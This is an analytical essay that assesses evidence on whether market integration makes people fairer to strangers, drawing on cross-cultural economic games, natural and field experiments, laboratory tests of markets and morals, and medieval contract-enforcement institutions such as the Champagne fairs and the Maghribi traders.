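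If Tracer is right, a high offer in New Guinea may reflect something other than fairness, and offers do not measure the same thing everywhere. His explanation fits the dictator game less well, because an anonymous giver cannot collect on a debt and the receiver cannot refuse. Perhaps people keep their habits of giving even where they gain nothing from them. Leaving out the Sursurunga raises the correlation from 0.72 to 0.76, and leaving out the Au raises it to 0.84. But removing an exception always improves the fit, and the exceptions show that a society can develop generous norms with hardly any trade.

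The religion result is much weaker. Only 11% of the players did not follow a world religion, and most of them lived in Africa, including all the Hadza players. Once the regression controlled for differences between continents, the estimated effect of religion on all offers fell from about 6 percentage points to 0.3. The effect of market integration rose slightly, from 0.12 to 0.16 percentage points of the stake for each percentage point of calories that people bought. Within Africa alone, the religion effect was again about 6 points, so religion may matter, but Henrich and colleagues call any conclusion about it tentative. The Tsimane, who are all Christians, offered no more in the dictator game than the Hadza. The yes-or-no variable for religion also doesn't measure whether people believe in a god who watches how they treat others, the belief central to theories of religion and cooperation.

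The correlation rests on only 15 populations, and adding more players from the same villages would not increase that number. By resampling the 15 averages, Henrich and colleagues estimated that the true correlation lies between 0.4 and 1.0. At the lower end, purchased calories would account for 16% of the variation instead of 52%. The market effect in the dictator game held up in a stricter regression that treated only whole populations as independent evidence. The ultimatum result is more fragile. The team reran that analysis without the Tsimane because of problems in two sessions there. Some players had heard the rules one day and played the next, and another group had played straight after church. Without the Tsimane, a market effect of that size would arise by chance about 13 times in 100, which is too often to count as firm evidence.

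The choice of sites also depended partly on which researchers already knew a community well and were free to go. The sites covered a good range of market integration but were not a random sample of human societies.

### Who punishes low offers?

The second round also tested a prediction about punishment. Reputation weakens as communities grow, so for a large community to stay cooperative, more of its members must be willing to punish unfairness themselves, even when doing so leaves them worse off. Henrich and colleagues call this diffuse punishment because much of the population shares responsibility for it.

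Each player's minimum acceptable offer was the lowest offer, up to half the stake, that the player would not reject or punish. Someone who rejects offers of 0% and 10% but accepts 20% has a minimum of 20%. The average minimum in the ultimatum game was 7% on Yasawa, where villages have about 100 people, and 38% among the Gusii, whose communities have about 4,000. In the third-party game, the averages were 4% and 41%. With other factors held constant, the regression predicts that as a community grows from 50 to 5,000 people, the most common minimum rises from 0%, which means accepting any offer, to 50%.

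The link between community size and refusing low offers rests heavily on two populations. Only the Gusii and the Maragoli live in communities averaging more than 2,000 people. Both are farming peoples in Kenya, and the same researcher ran the games with both. The simple correlation between average community size and average minimum offer in the ultimatum game is about 0.6, but without those two populations it is roughly −0.1. Villagers in Isanga (1,500 people) and the Samburu (2,000) accepted almost anything, as the islanders of Yasawa did. The third-party game gives better support, with a correlation of about 0.6 even without the Gusii and Maragoli. The full regressions take more into account than these averages do, but I would still put more trust in the claim about onlookers who punish than in the claim about people who refuse low offers.

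Fear of punishment does not seem to explain why more market-integrated communities make higher offers. The market effect was unchanged when the regressions included the average minimum offer that players in each population would accept. Players can also misjudge each other badly. Among the Maragoli, recipients in the ultimatum game wanted at least 30% on average but were offered 25%, the lowest average for that game in any of the populations. Surprisingly, offers were usually smaller in the third-party game, where an onlooker could punish the dictator, than in the dictator game. They averaged 32% and 37% respectively. Henrich and colleagues leave this as an open question.

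### Do the games reflect daily life?

A Hadza forager who offers a quarter of the stake to an anonymous partner may still share food every day with people he knows. Henrich and colleagues think this is why the games suit their purpose. Cash and anonymity both suggest a market transaction, so players fall back on their norms for dealing with people outside lasting relationships. But the results could also have a less interesting explanation, which is that people who use money every day recognise the situation and know how they are supposed to behave, while others are guessing.

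Researchers can test whether the games reflect real cooperation by comparing them with observed behaviour. Gurven, who ran the games among the Tsimane, examined how the two relate in a 2008 paper with Winking. *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation* reports that earlier studies using anonymous dictator and ultimatum games found little correspondence with real cooperation in small-scale societies, although some research in industrial societies did find one. In the study's own game, players distributed resources among people they could identify, as they already did in daily life, and their behaviour matched real cooperation.

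This weakens the case for treating a low offer as evidence that a people is selfish. It weakens the narrower claim about strangers less, because sharing within a camp does not involve strangers either. To challenge that claim, critics would need to show that people in societies with low offers treat real outsiders as fairly as city dwellers do, and comparing camp sharing with games does not test that.

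### Culture or surroundings?

Hadza foragers and Missouri townspeople differ in language, religion and customs, but also in wealth, climate and the size of their settlements. If they play economic games differently, either set of differences could be responsible. Lamba and Mace (2011), in *Demography and ecology drive variation in cooperation across human populations*, object that cross-cultural studies confuse the two sets of differences because they mostly sample one population per society. They studied several villages of a single people, the Pahari Korwa of central India, and had the villagers contribute money to a common pot. They also measured cooperation through the distribution of salt. If shared culture determines cooperation, these villages should cooperate to a similar degree.

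About 4% of the variation in money contributions was between villages. Lamba and Mace considered this comparable to the 12% that Henrich's team had found between societies in the first round of ultimatum games, and concluded that local conditions drive the differences.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2012), in *Culture does account for variation in game behaviour*, reply that 12% is three times 4%. They add that most of their sites included more than one community (8 of 15 in the first round and 11 of 16 in the second, counting a group of American students). In the second round, 10% to 38% of the variation was between sites, depending on the game and the decision, while only 2% to 5% was between communities at the same site. They also doubt the predictors that Lamba and Mace found, because with dozens of variables to try, some will match by chance. Age and the number of guests invited to a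 festival were associated with contributions of money, while the number of adult sisters and the size of the village were associated with cooperation over salt.

The reply is right about the numbers but does not fully answer the objection. Sites differ in both culture and environment, so finding that most of the variation lies between sites does not show which of the two causes it. One of the reply's own figures also supports Lamba and Mace. Among the Tsimane, 13% of the variation in ultimatum offers lay between communities, about the same share as lay between whole societies in the first round. Henrich and colleagues acknowledge that differences between villages are largest in the smallest-scale societies.

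The best evidence that culture matters comes from places where two peoples share one environment. In the Ecuadorian Amazon, the anthropologist John Patton compared two groups who lived in the same village but spoke different languages, and found substantial differences in how they played. In contrast, the Au and Gnau, who also speak different languages and live in villages 1.5 kilometres apart, made ultimatum offers that did not differ significantly. Both comparisons involve few people, but together they suggest that neighbours sometimes keep separate norms and sometimes come to share them.

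Henrich and colleagues see culture and environment as compatible explanations, because norms can adapt to local conditions. This is plausible, but it makes their theory harder to refute, since a link between environment and generosity would also fit it.

Large differences can also arise where everyone buys their food. Nettle, Colléony and Cockerill (2011), in *Variation in Cooperative Behaviour within a Single City*, ran dictator games with randomly chosen residents of two neighbourhoods in Newcastle upon Tyne, England, one affluent and one deprived but otherwise similar in most ways. The average gift was close to half the stake in the affluent neighbourhood and close to a tenth in the deprived one. That gap is about twice as wide as the one between the most and least generous of the 15 populations, and the share of calories people buy can hardly explain it.

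Henrich and colleagues expect that their measure, the share of calories people buy, also captures other institutions that support trade, such as the rule of law, which they did not measure directly. A town that buys all its food is likely to have police, courts, schools and roads, and any of these might lead people to treat strangers more fairly. A community that already treated strangers fairly would also find it easier to trade, and a survey taken at one moment can't be used to tell whether the fairness or the trade came first.

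## Do markets make people fairer, or do fair people build markets?

Montesquieu thought that commerce cured prejudice and went together with good manners, an idea now known as the *doux commerce* ("gentle trade") thesis. Across 15 populations, Henrich and colleagues found that people who buy more of their food make higher offers. If Montesquieu was right, they do so because trade has taught them to deal fairly with strangers. But the correlation would look much the same if fair people took to trade more readily.

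### Why the correlation cannot settle the direction

Suppose that in a village of 100 people, 50 would give a stranger 40% of a sum of money and the other 50 would give 20%. Traders prefer honest partners, so 40 of the more generous people end up working at the market, along with 10 of the others. The market workers then give 36% on average, and the rest of the village gives 24%. An experimenter would find a gap of 12 percentage points, even though working at the market had not made anyone more generous.

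Trust seems to come before some kinds of trade. *Financial market exposure increases generalized trust* (Jha, Shayo and Weiss, 2025) cites research showing that trusting people are more likely to own stocks and that people invest less after corporate scandals damage their trust.

Wealth, weaker ties to extended family or the rule of law could also cause both fairness and trade. Henrich and colleagues adjusted for players' income and wealth, but not for the law. *Market Institutions and the Evolution of Culture* describes an experiment with two laboratory markets, one that enforced every contract and one that let people break their agreements. Generalized trust, the belief that most people can be trusted, was the same in both. Without enforcement, people learned to tell trustworthy partners from the rest. But a laboratory session is weak evidence about the effects of growing up in a town with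 working courts.

To separate these explanations, researchers have compared neighbours who live under the same laws, followed families who moved to better-connected places, and decided at random who gets to trade.

### Neighbours in Greenland

In some Greenlandic villages, people who earn their living in the market economy live beside others who depend largely on hunting, fishing and personal exchange. *Market Participation and Moral Decision-Making* (Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco, 2023) reports experiments with 543 people in 13 such villages. Neighbours share a climate, a local government and the same distance from the nearest court, so these factors cannot explain differences between them.

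Marginal Revolution's *The Invisible Hand Increases Trust, Cooperation, and Universal Moral Action* (2022), a post on an economics blog, describes the task, in which each player rolled a die in private and was paid more for reporting a higher number. Nobody could catch an individual liar, but lying shows up in a group's average. If 100 honest people each roll a die, their average will be about 3.5, and chance will rarely move it by more than 0.35 either way. If they report an average of 4.5, some of them are lying. In some versions, a low report benefited another person, either a fellow villager or an outsider, so exaggerating took money from that person.

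Market participants behaved more honestly towards anonymous others, and they treated villagers and outsiders alike. People outside the market economy cheated less when a fellow villager would be harmed, but not when an outsider would. They had a norm of honesty but applied it to a smaller circle, a pattern that Agneman calls parochial honesty in *Essays on the political economy of development*.

The study's weakness is that nobody assigned the villagers to their occupations. A shopkeeper may prefer to hire someone known for honesty, and someone who gets on easily with outsiders may look for paid work. Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco found that childhood background, kinship structure, cultural identity, contact with the wider world, and exposure to religious and political institutions did not account for the difference. These checks rule out many other explanations, but they can't rule out an unmeasured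 difference in character.

The result also fits poorly with the view of Henrich and colleagues that whole communities share norms, regardless of what each household buys. If they do, neighbours in Greenland should behave alike too. Perhaps occupation is a better measure of market experience than what the household ate yesterday, or perhaps people learn more from their own daily dealings than the shared-norms view implies.

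Marginal Revolution also describes an experiment in Italy by Baldassarri, in which people returned lost letters more often in areas where market exchange was dominant. Help for insiders and outsiders rose together. This is useful evidence because the people who found the letters were not playing a game in front of a researcher. But these areas may differ from the rest of Italy in wealth and in the quality of their public institutions, so the direction of cause is as uncertain as in the 15 populations.

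### American railways and the names of children

The United States had about 9,000 miles of railway in 1850 and about 238,000 in 1920. Posch and Raz (2024), in *Markets Make Humans WEIRDer*, used this expansion to study what happens to a community's culture when its links to markets improve. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) They measured each county's market access by adding up the populations of all other counties, after shrinking each one according to the cost of trading with it:

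market access of county *o* = the sum, over every other county *d*, of N / τ^8.22,

where N is the population of county *d* and τ is the cost of trade between the two. If transport adds 10% to the price of goods, τ is 1.1, and a county of 100,000 people adds about 46,000 to the total. If transport adds 50%, the same county adds only about 3,600.

A county can gain market access without any new track of its own, for example when a new line shortens the route between two distant cities. This matters because railway companies may have chosen to build in places that were already booming or open to outsiders. Posch and Raz adjusted for the railways in each county and up to 40 miles around it, so the remaining differences in market access came largely from changes further away.

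Posch and Raz studied the names parents gave their children because the census did not ask people whether they trusted strangers. For each name, their index divides the share of local children who have it by the sum of that share and the share elsewhere in the country, then multiplies by 100. If 3% of a county's boys and 1% of boys elsewhere have a name, that name scores 75 in the county. A name equally common in both places scores 50. Posch and Raz interpret a high score as a sign that parents identified with their local community more than with the nation.

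As counties gained market access, parents gave their children less local names, even after adjustment for nearby railways. The size of the effect is less clear. The 2024 draft reports a fall of 0.93 points for a 1% rise in market access, but the regression uses the logarithm of market access, so the fall more plausibly corresponds to a rise by a factor of about 2.7. The evidence from marriages is weaker. People in better-connected counties were somewhat less likely to marry someone born in the same state or country, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after fuller adjustment for local railways.

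Families who moved provide a better test. Posch and Raz compared siblings born before and after their family moved to another state, which controls for anything constant within a family, including its original values. Before the move, names followed the same trend in families heading to better-connected counties as in those heading to less-connected ones. One year after the move, newborns' scores in the first group had dropped by 2.45 points relative to the second, and after ten years the gap was 2.85. Posch and Raz acknowledge that a move also changes which names count as local, so parents who keep choosing names from their old home will appear less local in the new one, even if their outlook is the same.

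A later version of the study, *Doux Commerce* (Posch and Raz, 2025), uses more evidence, including election returns, tax records and patents. It reports that greater market access increased trust, tolerance and cooperation with strangers. Counties that gained access did not systematically attract migrants who already had these traits. Newcomers changed quickly after they arrived, mainly if they worked in industries that depend heavily on commerce. If prosperity or new ideas were responsible, utility workers and public officials should have changed about as much as people in wholesale or transport.

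The case against law as a hidden cause is weaker. In their 2024 draft, Posch and Raz found support for only one indirect route from railways to culture, the development of legal institutions, although including it in the regressions made little difference. By July 2025, they considered it unlikely that law, economic development, population diversity or access to information explained the effects. Adjusting for such factors is tricky because trade may itself have produced better courts, which would make the courts part of how markets changed people rather than a rival explanation.

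Market access also reduced the support people received from relatives. Slashdot's *Do Markets Make Us Moral?*, a short summary of press coverage, describes this as a weakening of family-based care for the vulnerable. An elderly widow who had relied on her nephews could have lost more than she gained from friendlier strangers. The American evidence therefore suggests that markets shifted cooperation from relatives to strangers, but it does not show whether kindness increased overall.

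The main weakness is that the evidence is indirect. Names reveal something about identity, and according to Slashdot's summary, Posch and Raz inferred trust from the language of local newspapers. Neither shows how people treated strangers, such as whether shopkeepers gave them the right change.

### Trading stocks in Israel

When an experimenter randomly chooses who takes part in a market, the results can't be explained by fair people choosing to trade. Before Israel's 2015 election, Jha and colleagues surveyed 1,345 Jewish Israelis and randomly chose 1,036 of them to receive an investment in an Israeli or Palestinian stock. Each investment was worth about $50 or $100, when the average daily wage was a little under $80. Every week, for four or seven weeks, participants could buy or sell up to a tenth of their holding. They had to submit a decision each week, even if it was to do nothing,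 or they lost that tenth.

Afterwards, Jha and colleagues asked a standard survey question, whether "most people can be trusted" or "you need to be very careful in dealing with people". In the control group, 23.8% chose trust. The investors were 5.9 percentage points more likely to do so, equivalent to changing the answer of about one person in 17. Allowing two standard errors either way, the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 11 points. If investing had no effect, a difference this large in the predicted direction would arise by chance in 1.6% of such experiments. Counting differences in both directions, as researchers more commonly do, roughly doubles that figure.

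Jha and colleagues argue that investors became more trusting because they saw that strangers with the right incentives could serve their interests. They had expected the effect to depend on whether the stock made money, but trust rose about as much among the 301 investors whose stock fell. This casts some doubt on their explanation, because those investors had not seen strangers make money for them. However, no stock fell by more than 12%, and the investment had been a gift, so most of them still ended up with more money than they started with.

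Another explanation is that the participants learned to trust the researchers. They never owned the stocks, but held a claim on the researchers' account that tracked the price, so they had to rely on people they had never met to keep their word, who did. Jha and colleagues showed that the size of the gift made little difference, which counts against the idea that extra money improved people's mood. But a university keeping its promise might have had some effect even without the stocks.

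Stock trading has little in common with exchange in a village. A villager selling yams can hide the rotten ones at the bottom of the basket, and a buyer can refuse to come back or warn her friends. An investor who clicks "hold" once a week meets nobody, has no chance to cheat and builds no reputation. The only important similarity is that people's welfare depends on strangers. The outcomes also differ, since believing that others are trustworthy is not the same as treating them fairly. The Israeli experiment is good evidence that taking part in a market can change what people believe about strangers, but weak evidence about how the Hadza or the Au would behave if they began to buy more of their food.

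### A ride to market in Congo

Kananga, a city of about 1.6 million people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, has very bad roads. A 50-kilometre journey can take four hours by motorbike, and most villagers can't afford one, so they walk for days or stay at home. A local charity offers villagers a free weekly ride to the city's central market. *Markets and the Making of 'Modern' Sensibilities?* (Jaravel, Ngoma and colleagues, 2022) sets out a plan to use this programme as an experiment.

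Under the plan, 100 randomly chosen villages receive the rides and 100 similar villages do not. The researchers interview about 2,800 people, including friends of the travellers and villagers with no connection to them, to see whether any change in values spreads to people who stayed at home.

The design also separates two ways markets might make people fairer. In half of the villages that receive rides, travellers get a fixed stall inside the market, where customers can find them again. In the other half, they sell in the street to whoever passes. If peaceful contact with many strangers is enough to make people fairer, street selling should work too. But Jaravel and colleagues cite work by Rustagi on old meat markets in Ethiopia, which suggests that sellers become honest because buyers cannot easily judge quality and return to those they trust. If so, the stallholders should change more.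 To become fairer to strangers, though, they would have to make a habit of the honesty that is profitable with regular customers, and stay honest with customers they will never see again.

The researchers planned to wait until about six months after the rides ended, then run dictator games and a cheating game in which the other player might be a relative or a stranger. They also planned to ask villagers about trust, family quarrels, how many people they can rely on in difficult times, and whether they think one person's gain must be another's loss. The results would show whether Congolese villagers, like Americans of the railway age, grow closer to strangers and further from their kin.

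If villagers randomly assigned to receive rides treated strangers more fairly than other villagers did, the difference would be hard to explain by wealthier or more honest people choosing to trade. The rides could still work partly by raising incomes. A finding of no difference would be harder to interpret, because norms that took generations to develop elsewhere may not appear after a few months of trips to town. The experiment tests only whether markets make people fairer. Fairness might also make markets easier to establish, but that would need a separate test.

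### The case that markets erode morals

Critics of commerce since Marx have argued that markets make people treat one another as a means to profit. The best-known experiment supporting them, Falk and Szech's *Morals and Markets* (2013), used mice left over from animal research that laboratories would otherwise have killed. Participants first watched a video of mice suffocating in gas. Some then decided alone whether to take 10 euros and let a mouse die. Others bargained in pairs, a buyer and a seller, over how to split 20 euros, and if they agreed, a mouse died.

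Of those who decided alone, 46% took the money, and 72% of the sellers were willing to accept 10 euros or less. Falk and Szech concluded that markets lower people's moral standards. But the people who decided alone did so once, while the pairs bargained for ten rounds, and a seller counted as willing if he accepted 10 euros or less in any round. Someone with a 10% chance of giving in during each round has a 65% chance of giving in at least once in ten.

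Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, varied whether people traded in a market separately from how many rounds they played. Their subjects were 666 students in Zurich, and they replaced the mouse with a donation of 60 Swiss francs, enough to pay for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. Students could split 20 francs between two people, but the patient then lost the donation. In a separate group, 61 of 62 students expected most people to think taking the money was wrong.

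The table shows the share of students willing to cancel the donation for 10 francs or less. For those who played ten rounds, the result depends on whether it is based on each student's lowest price, as in Falk and Szech, or their median price.

| Setting | One round | Ten rounds, lowest price | Ten rounds, median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% | 57.1% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% | 56.6% |

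When the number of rounds was the same, the market made no significant difference. Playing ten rounds lowered standards in both settings, even when judged by the median price, so the extra chances to give in do not explain the whole effect. Among the students who decided alone for ten rounds, about 40% named the same price every time, and they were no more willing to cancel the donation than students who decided once. The others changed their price between rounds. In their strictest round, 42% of them would cancel the donation for 10 francs or less, compared with about 90% in their most lenient round. Bartling and colleagues suggest that a good deed in one round may have excused a worse one in another.

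This removes the support that the mouse experiment seemed to give to the claim, but Bartling and colleagues themselves say it does not show that markets are harmless. Bargaining also hides the lowest sum a person would have accepted. Someone who would have cancelled the donation for 8 francs but was offered 12 appears more principled than he is. Bartling and colleagues avoided this problem by counting everyone who would accept any sum up to 20 francs. Based on the lowest prices from the ten-round games, that was 85% of people in the market and 79% of people deciding alone. With about 100 people in each group, that gap could easily be due to chance, but the experiment could also have missed a real difference of 10 points.

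More recent work suggests that the answer depends on the kind of market. In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024) let people earn money through trades that cancelled donations for measles vaccines, and compared these traders with people who decided alone the same number of times. When each trader could exchange only one unit, morals declined somewhat. When any trader could supply the whole market, trading was statistically indistinguishable from what purely selfish people would do, and 83% of participants tried to make trades that brought them a tiny gain at a large cost to the charity, compared with 16% in the one-unit market.

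The main reason was that participants thought somebody else would make the trade anyway. Those who believed that others could easily replace them traded more, as did those whom the researchers led to believe this by showing them selected results from earlier sessions. On average, participants rated trading as about equally inappropriate in every kind of market, so the large market weakened their willingness to follow the norm more than it changed the norm itself.

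These experiments test how an hour of bargaining affects students in Bonn, Zurich or Amsterdam, who have bought their food all their lives, not what happens to a society when it begins to trade, so they do not contradict the studies of Greenland and the American railways. The harm in the experiments also falls on the mouse or the patient, who have no part in the bargain. A buyer can reject a bad deal or buy from another stall, which gives a seller a reason to treat her well.

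This can't be the whole difference, because in Greenland the market participants were also honest with outsiders who were not their customers. The excuse that Ziegler and colleagues identified may explain the rest. A villager who lies about his die roll takes money that somebody else would have received, and he can't tell himself that another player would have taken it anyway.

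## How did medieval merchants trade with strangers before states enforced contracts?

Sellers have a reason to provide sound goods to customers who may return, but long-distance merchants in medieval Europe often had no such customers. From about 1180, many of them met at the Champagne fairs, a cycle of six fairs a year in four towns of what is now north-eastern France. Flemish and French dealers brought wool and cloth there, and Italians and Provençals brought spices and luxuries. They often sold on credit or promised to deliver goods later, so a cloth dealer might have to trust a man who could go home across the Alps and never return. Economists explain this trust by institutions that made a merchant's future income depend on his honesty. Historians have disputed their accounts of who ran those institutions and how much they mattered.

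### A judge who keeps records

*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models merchants who are entirely selfish and never meet the same partner twice. Each deal is a Prisoner's Dilemma. For example, if both merchants are honest, each earns 10 coins. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 30 and the partner loses 20. If both cheat, or if they refuse to deal, each gets 0.

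A merchant's choice depends on how much he values his later deals, with anyone, compared with today's. If a profit of 1 from the next deal is worth δ to him now, all his later deals together are worth δ/(1 − δ) deals today, or five deals if δ = 5/6.

If everyone knew everyone else's record, the merchants would not need a judge. Each could punish any partner who had cheated in his last deal, and with these payoffs honesty would pay as long as later deals were worth two of today's. But a dealer from Ghent cannot know how a man from Siena treated somebody else last spring. If nobody has such information, everybody cheats. Milgrom and colleagues therefore add a judge, who has no power to use force:

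1. Before a deal, each merchant can pay the judge 2 coins to learn whether his partner has any unpaid judgments.
2. The two merchants deal.
3. A merchant whose partner cheats him can complain, which costs 5 coins, but only if he consulted the judge beforehand.
4. The judge finds out the truth and awards the victim 20 coins. Moving money is expensive, so paying the award costs the cheat 25.
5. The cheat pays or refuses. If he refuses, the judge records it.

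Each merchant then has four decisions to make, and self-interest favours the rules every time.

| Decision | If he follows the rules | If he doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Consult the judge? | 10 − 2 = 8 | 0 |
| Deal honestly? | 10 | 30 − 25 = 5 |
| Complain about a cheat? | 20 − 5 = 15 | 0 |
| Pay a judgment? | 5 × 8 − 25 = 15 | 0 |

Merchants have a reason to consult the judge because a merchant who has not done so cannot complain, so his partner can safely cheat him. They have a reason to pay a judgment because a merchant who refuses earns nothing from then on. Other merchants avoid him out of self-interest, since he has no future business left to lose by cheating them too. Because they lose nothing by shunning a cheat, the second-order free-rider problem disappears, and a large community with such a judge doesn't need many members who will punish at their own expense.

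The award has to fall within a certain range. If it costs the cheat less than 20, he does better to cheat and pay up. If it costs him more than 40, which is the value of five later deals at 8 coins each, he does better to leave for good, and his victim then has no reason to spend 5 coins on a complaint. Milgrom and colleagues take the profit from an honest deal as 1 and write the condition as

(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ the larger of α − 1 and f(C),

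where Q is the price of consulting the judge, J the award, C the cost of complaining, α the profit from cheating, and f(x) what it costs a cheat to hand over x. In the example, this reads 4 ≥ 2.5 ≥ 2.

The system can work even when conditions are much worse. In one case, cheating is seven times as profitable as honesty, consulting the judge takes a third of an honest profit, complaining costs three times that profit, and half of any payment is lost on the way. Honesty is still more profitable in the long run if future deals are together worth nine times today's deal. Since nobody cheats when the system works, merchants spend nothing on complaints or awards and pay only the consultation fee. With a fee of 2 coins, each merchant keeps 8 coins per deal instead of 10.

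Honest trade is one stable outcome in the model, but universal cheating is another, because a lone merchant who pays for information gains nothing when everybody expects to be cheated. The result also rests on the assumption that the judge always discovers the truth, which is generous in a dispute over whether a bale of cloth matched its sample.

### Why the judge must not take bribes

The judge can extort money from an honest merchant by threatening to report an unpaid judgment that doesn't exist, or he can sell a clean record to a cheat.

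Milgrom and colleagues show how merchants can defeat extortion by a judge, even if they can't warn one another. Each merchant expects that if he pays once, the judge will keep demanding money until trade is worthless to him. A merchant who gives in might as well cheat his next partner and disappear, which brings him at most 30 − 2 = 28 coins. If he refuses to pay and skips today's deal, he keeps later deals worth 40 coins. He therefore refuses, and the judge loses a fee. Knowing this, the judge makes no threats.

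Selling clean records is harder to prevent. If a cheat could buy one for 10 coins instead of paying a judgment of 25, cheating would earn him 20 coins and honesty 10. Traders would then learn nothing by consulting the judge, and the rest of the system would fail. Milgrom and colleagues call this the most difficult kind of corruption to deter, and they do not solve it.

They also use the model to explain why states eventually took over enforcement. When a state can seize a debtor's property, merchants no longer need to check every partner, which saves the 2 coins per deal. On their account, state courts lowered the cost of honest trade that merchants had already made possible.

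### When a whole town answers for one debt

The judge's system requires a record on each merchant. Avner Greif, an economic historian at Stanford, describes a system that needed much less information. In *The Birth of Impersonal Exchange* (2006), he defines impersonal exchange as trade in which a merchant doesn't expect to meet his partner again, doesn't know how the partner has behaved before, and can't report the partner to future partners.

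Greif argues that European towns supported trade between strangers through what he calls the community responsibility system. Suppose a Florentine buys cloth on credit in London for 100 coins, goes home and doesn't pay. The London court asks Florence for compensation. If Florence does nothing, London seizes goods worth 100 coins from any Florentines it can find and may jail them. Florence can protect its merchants by ending its trade with London, but if that trade earns Florence 400 coins a year, the town does better to make the debtor pay. A Florentine who expects his own town's court to pursue him has no reason to default. The London seller therefore needs to know only that the buyer comes from Florence.

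The system made biased courts useful. A town court might favor its own citizens over foreigners in any single case, but it had to consider what the town's other citizens would lose if it did. The system also didn't require towns to know every merchant's reputation or to have a central authority above them.

Greif, in *Institutions and Impersonal Exchange*, dates a shift from collective to individual legal responsibility to the late thirteenth century. P2P Foundation's *Birth of Impersonal Exchange*, a wiki entry, quotes his view that the collective system helped bring about its own replacement by trade under law. The system encouraged trade, which made towns larger and more numerous, and this growth weakened the conditions the system depended on. In a large town, people no longer all know who belongs, so a swindler can more easily lie about his home town or move to another after defaulting.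 The citizens also have less in common. A rich merchant with a good name of his own gains little from the town's collective credit, yet his warehouse abroad is the first that a foreign court will seize over a fellow citizen's debt, so he has good reason to want each man to answer for his own debts.

### What the records of the fairs contain

The Champagne fairs serve as an example for both theories, but Edwards and Ogilvie (2011) argue in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs* that the fairs support neither. They found no private judges. The counts of Champagne, who ruled the region almost independently until France annexed it in 1285, ran four tiers of courts. They also appointed fair-wardens, first recorded in 1174, to police the fairs and hear disputes. By the 1260s, the wardens could impose fines, jail people and confiscate property. Town and church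 courts competed with the wardens for cases. Foreign merchants used all of these courts, and some appealed against the wardens to higher ones. The counts also protected merchants on the road. When a French nobleman robbed some moneychangers on their way to a fair in 1148, the count wrote to the regent of France to demand compensation.

Legal historians have also disputed the idea that merchants across Europe shared a private legal code. Kadens, in *The Medieval Law Merchant*, calls it a myth and sees little room in medieval commerce for a specialised law. Edwards and Ogilvie add that "law merchant" in medieval documents usually refers to rules of procedure and proof that allowed quick hearings.

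This evidence damages the claim that merchants managed without the state more than it damages the model's mechanism. Milgrom and colleagues allow that the judge might be a local official, and they mention that the fairs jailed cheats. But a count could jail only those he could catch. Edwards and Ogilvie argue that merchants paid their debts after leaving Champagne because a defaulter could escape prosecution only by staying away from the fairs for good, and so losing profitable trade. In the model, a cheat also pays to avoid losing future trade. The two sides disagree mainly about who enforced this threat.

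Edwards and Ogilvie make a similar objection to Greif. From about 1260, the wardens could ban all of a town's merchants if its authorities failed to make a debtor pay. By then the fairs had dominated European trade for 80 years, and Edwards and Ogilvie found only two earlier mentions of bans, neither over an ordinary merchant's debt. Contrary to Greif's claim, merchants at the fairs did not generally live under the laws of their own communities. Only Italians and Provençals ever had consuls there, from the 1240s onwards, and the Flemish never did.

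Even after 1260, banning a town's merchants was a slow way to get a debt paid. Florence put off the wardens of the Champagne fairs for four years over one debt, and London put them off for seven over another. In 1299 the wardens asked the mayor of London to arrest a Florentine who owed 1,600 French livres to a merchant from Prato. The mayor decided that the man owed nothing, and the wardens threatened to ban the merchants of London instead of those of Florence. Edwards and Ogilvie conclude that the penalty fell on the justice system that had refused a remedy, not on the debtor's community. Yet Londoners who had borrowed nothing would have suffered for their mayor's decision, and the purpose was to make one town's court take a foreigner's claim seriously. That is close to Greif's mechanism, but run by a prince's officials. A stronger objection to Greif's account is that the fairs had already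 grown before the wardens used the ban.

A ruler strong enough to protect merchants can also rob them. In January 1297, during a war with Flanders, French royal officials arrested the Flemish merchants at the fair in Lagny and sold their goods for the crown. Yearly tax revenue from the other five fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–9 and 1,760 by about 1310. The crown had also been extorting money from Italian merchants, and in 1303 it banned exports of wool and unfinished cloth. The judge in the model stays honest because he would lose future fees if he cheated, but a king at war may care more about money now than about future fees.

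### The Maghribi traders' coalition

Greif's best-known case, the Maghribi traders, involves courts much less. They were Jewish merchants of North African origin who traded across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. Their letters survived in the Geniza, a store of discarded documents in a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo. A merchant in Fustat often sent goods to an agent in Sicily or Tunisia, who could keep some of the money and blame a bad market. Greif (2012) argues in *The Maghribi traders* that the merchants formed a coalition in which an agent who cheated one member expected to lose the business of the others too.

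Even a merchant who had lost nothing could have a reason to join in the punishment. Suppose an agent could steal goods worth 50. One merchant pays him 8 a year and will need him for about five years, so the job is worth 40, less than he could steal. If other members will hire an honest agent afterwards, he can expect ten years of work in total, worth 80, and he stays honest. A known cheat cannot expect that later work, so he has only the 40 to lose, and an employer would have to pay him more than 10 a year to keep him honest. Members therefore avoid him because he is more expensive, as long as they expect one another to do the same.

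Several letters fit this account. When people suspected Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, of embezzling another Maghribi's money, he complained that a correspondent was ashamed to receive his letters and that nobody would go into business with him. A merchant accused Yaḥyā ben Mūsā, a trader in Tunisia, of withholding the proceeds of a sale. Yaḥyā then wrote that people had turned hostile and that his debtors were refusing to pay.

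Edwards and Ogilvie argue in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* that none of Greif's examples proves that a coalition existed. They say that Maghribi traders used the legal system to enforce agreements with agents, although some also formed a web of trusted associates. According to Greif, they argue that Abūn's accusers spoke in a law court, that Yaḥyā's debtors were withholding money owed to his late father's estate, and that surviving documents are not enough to measure how often traders went to court.

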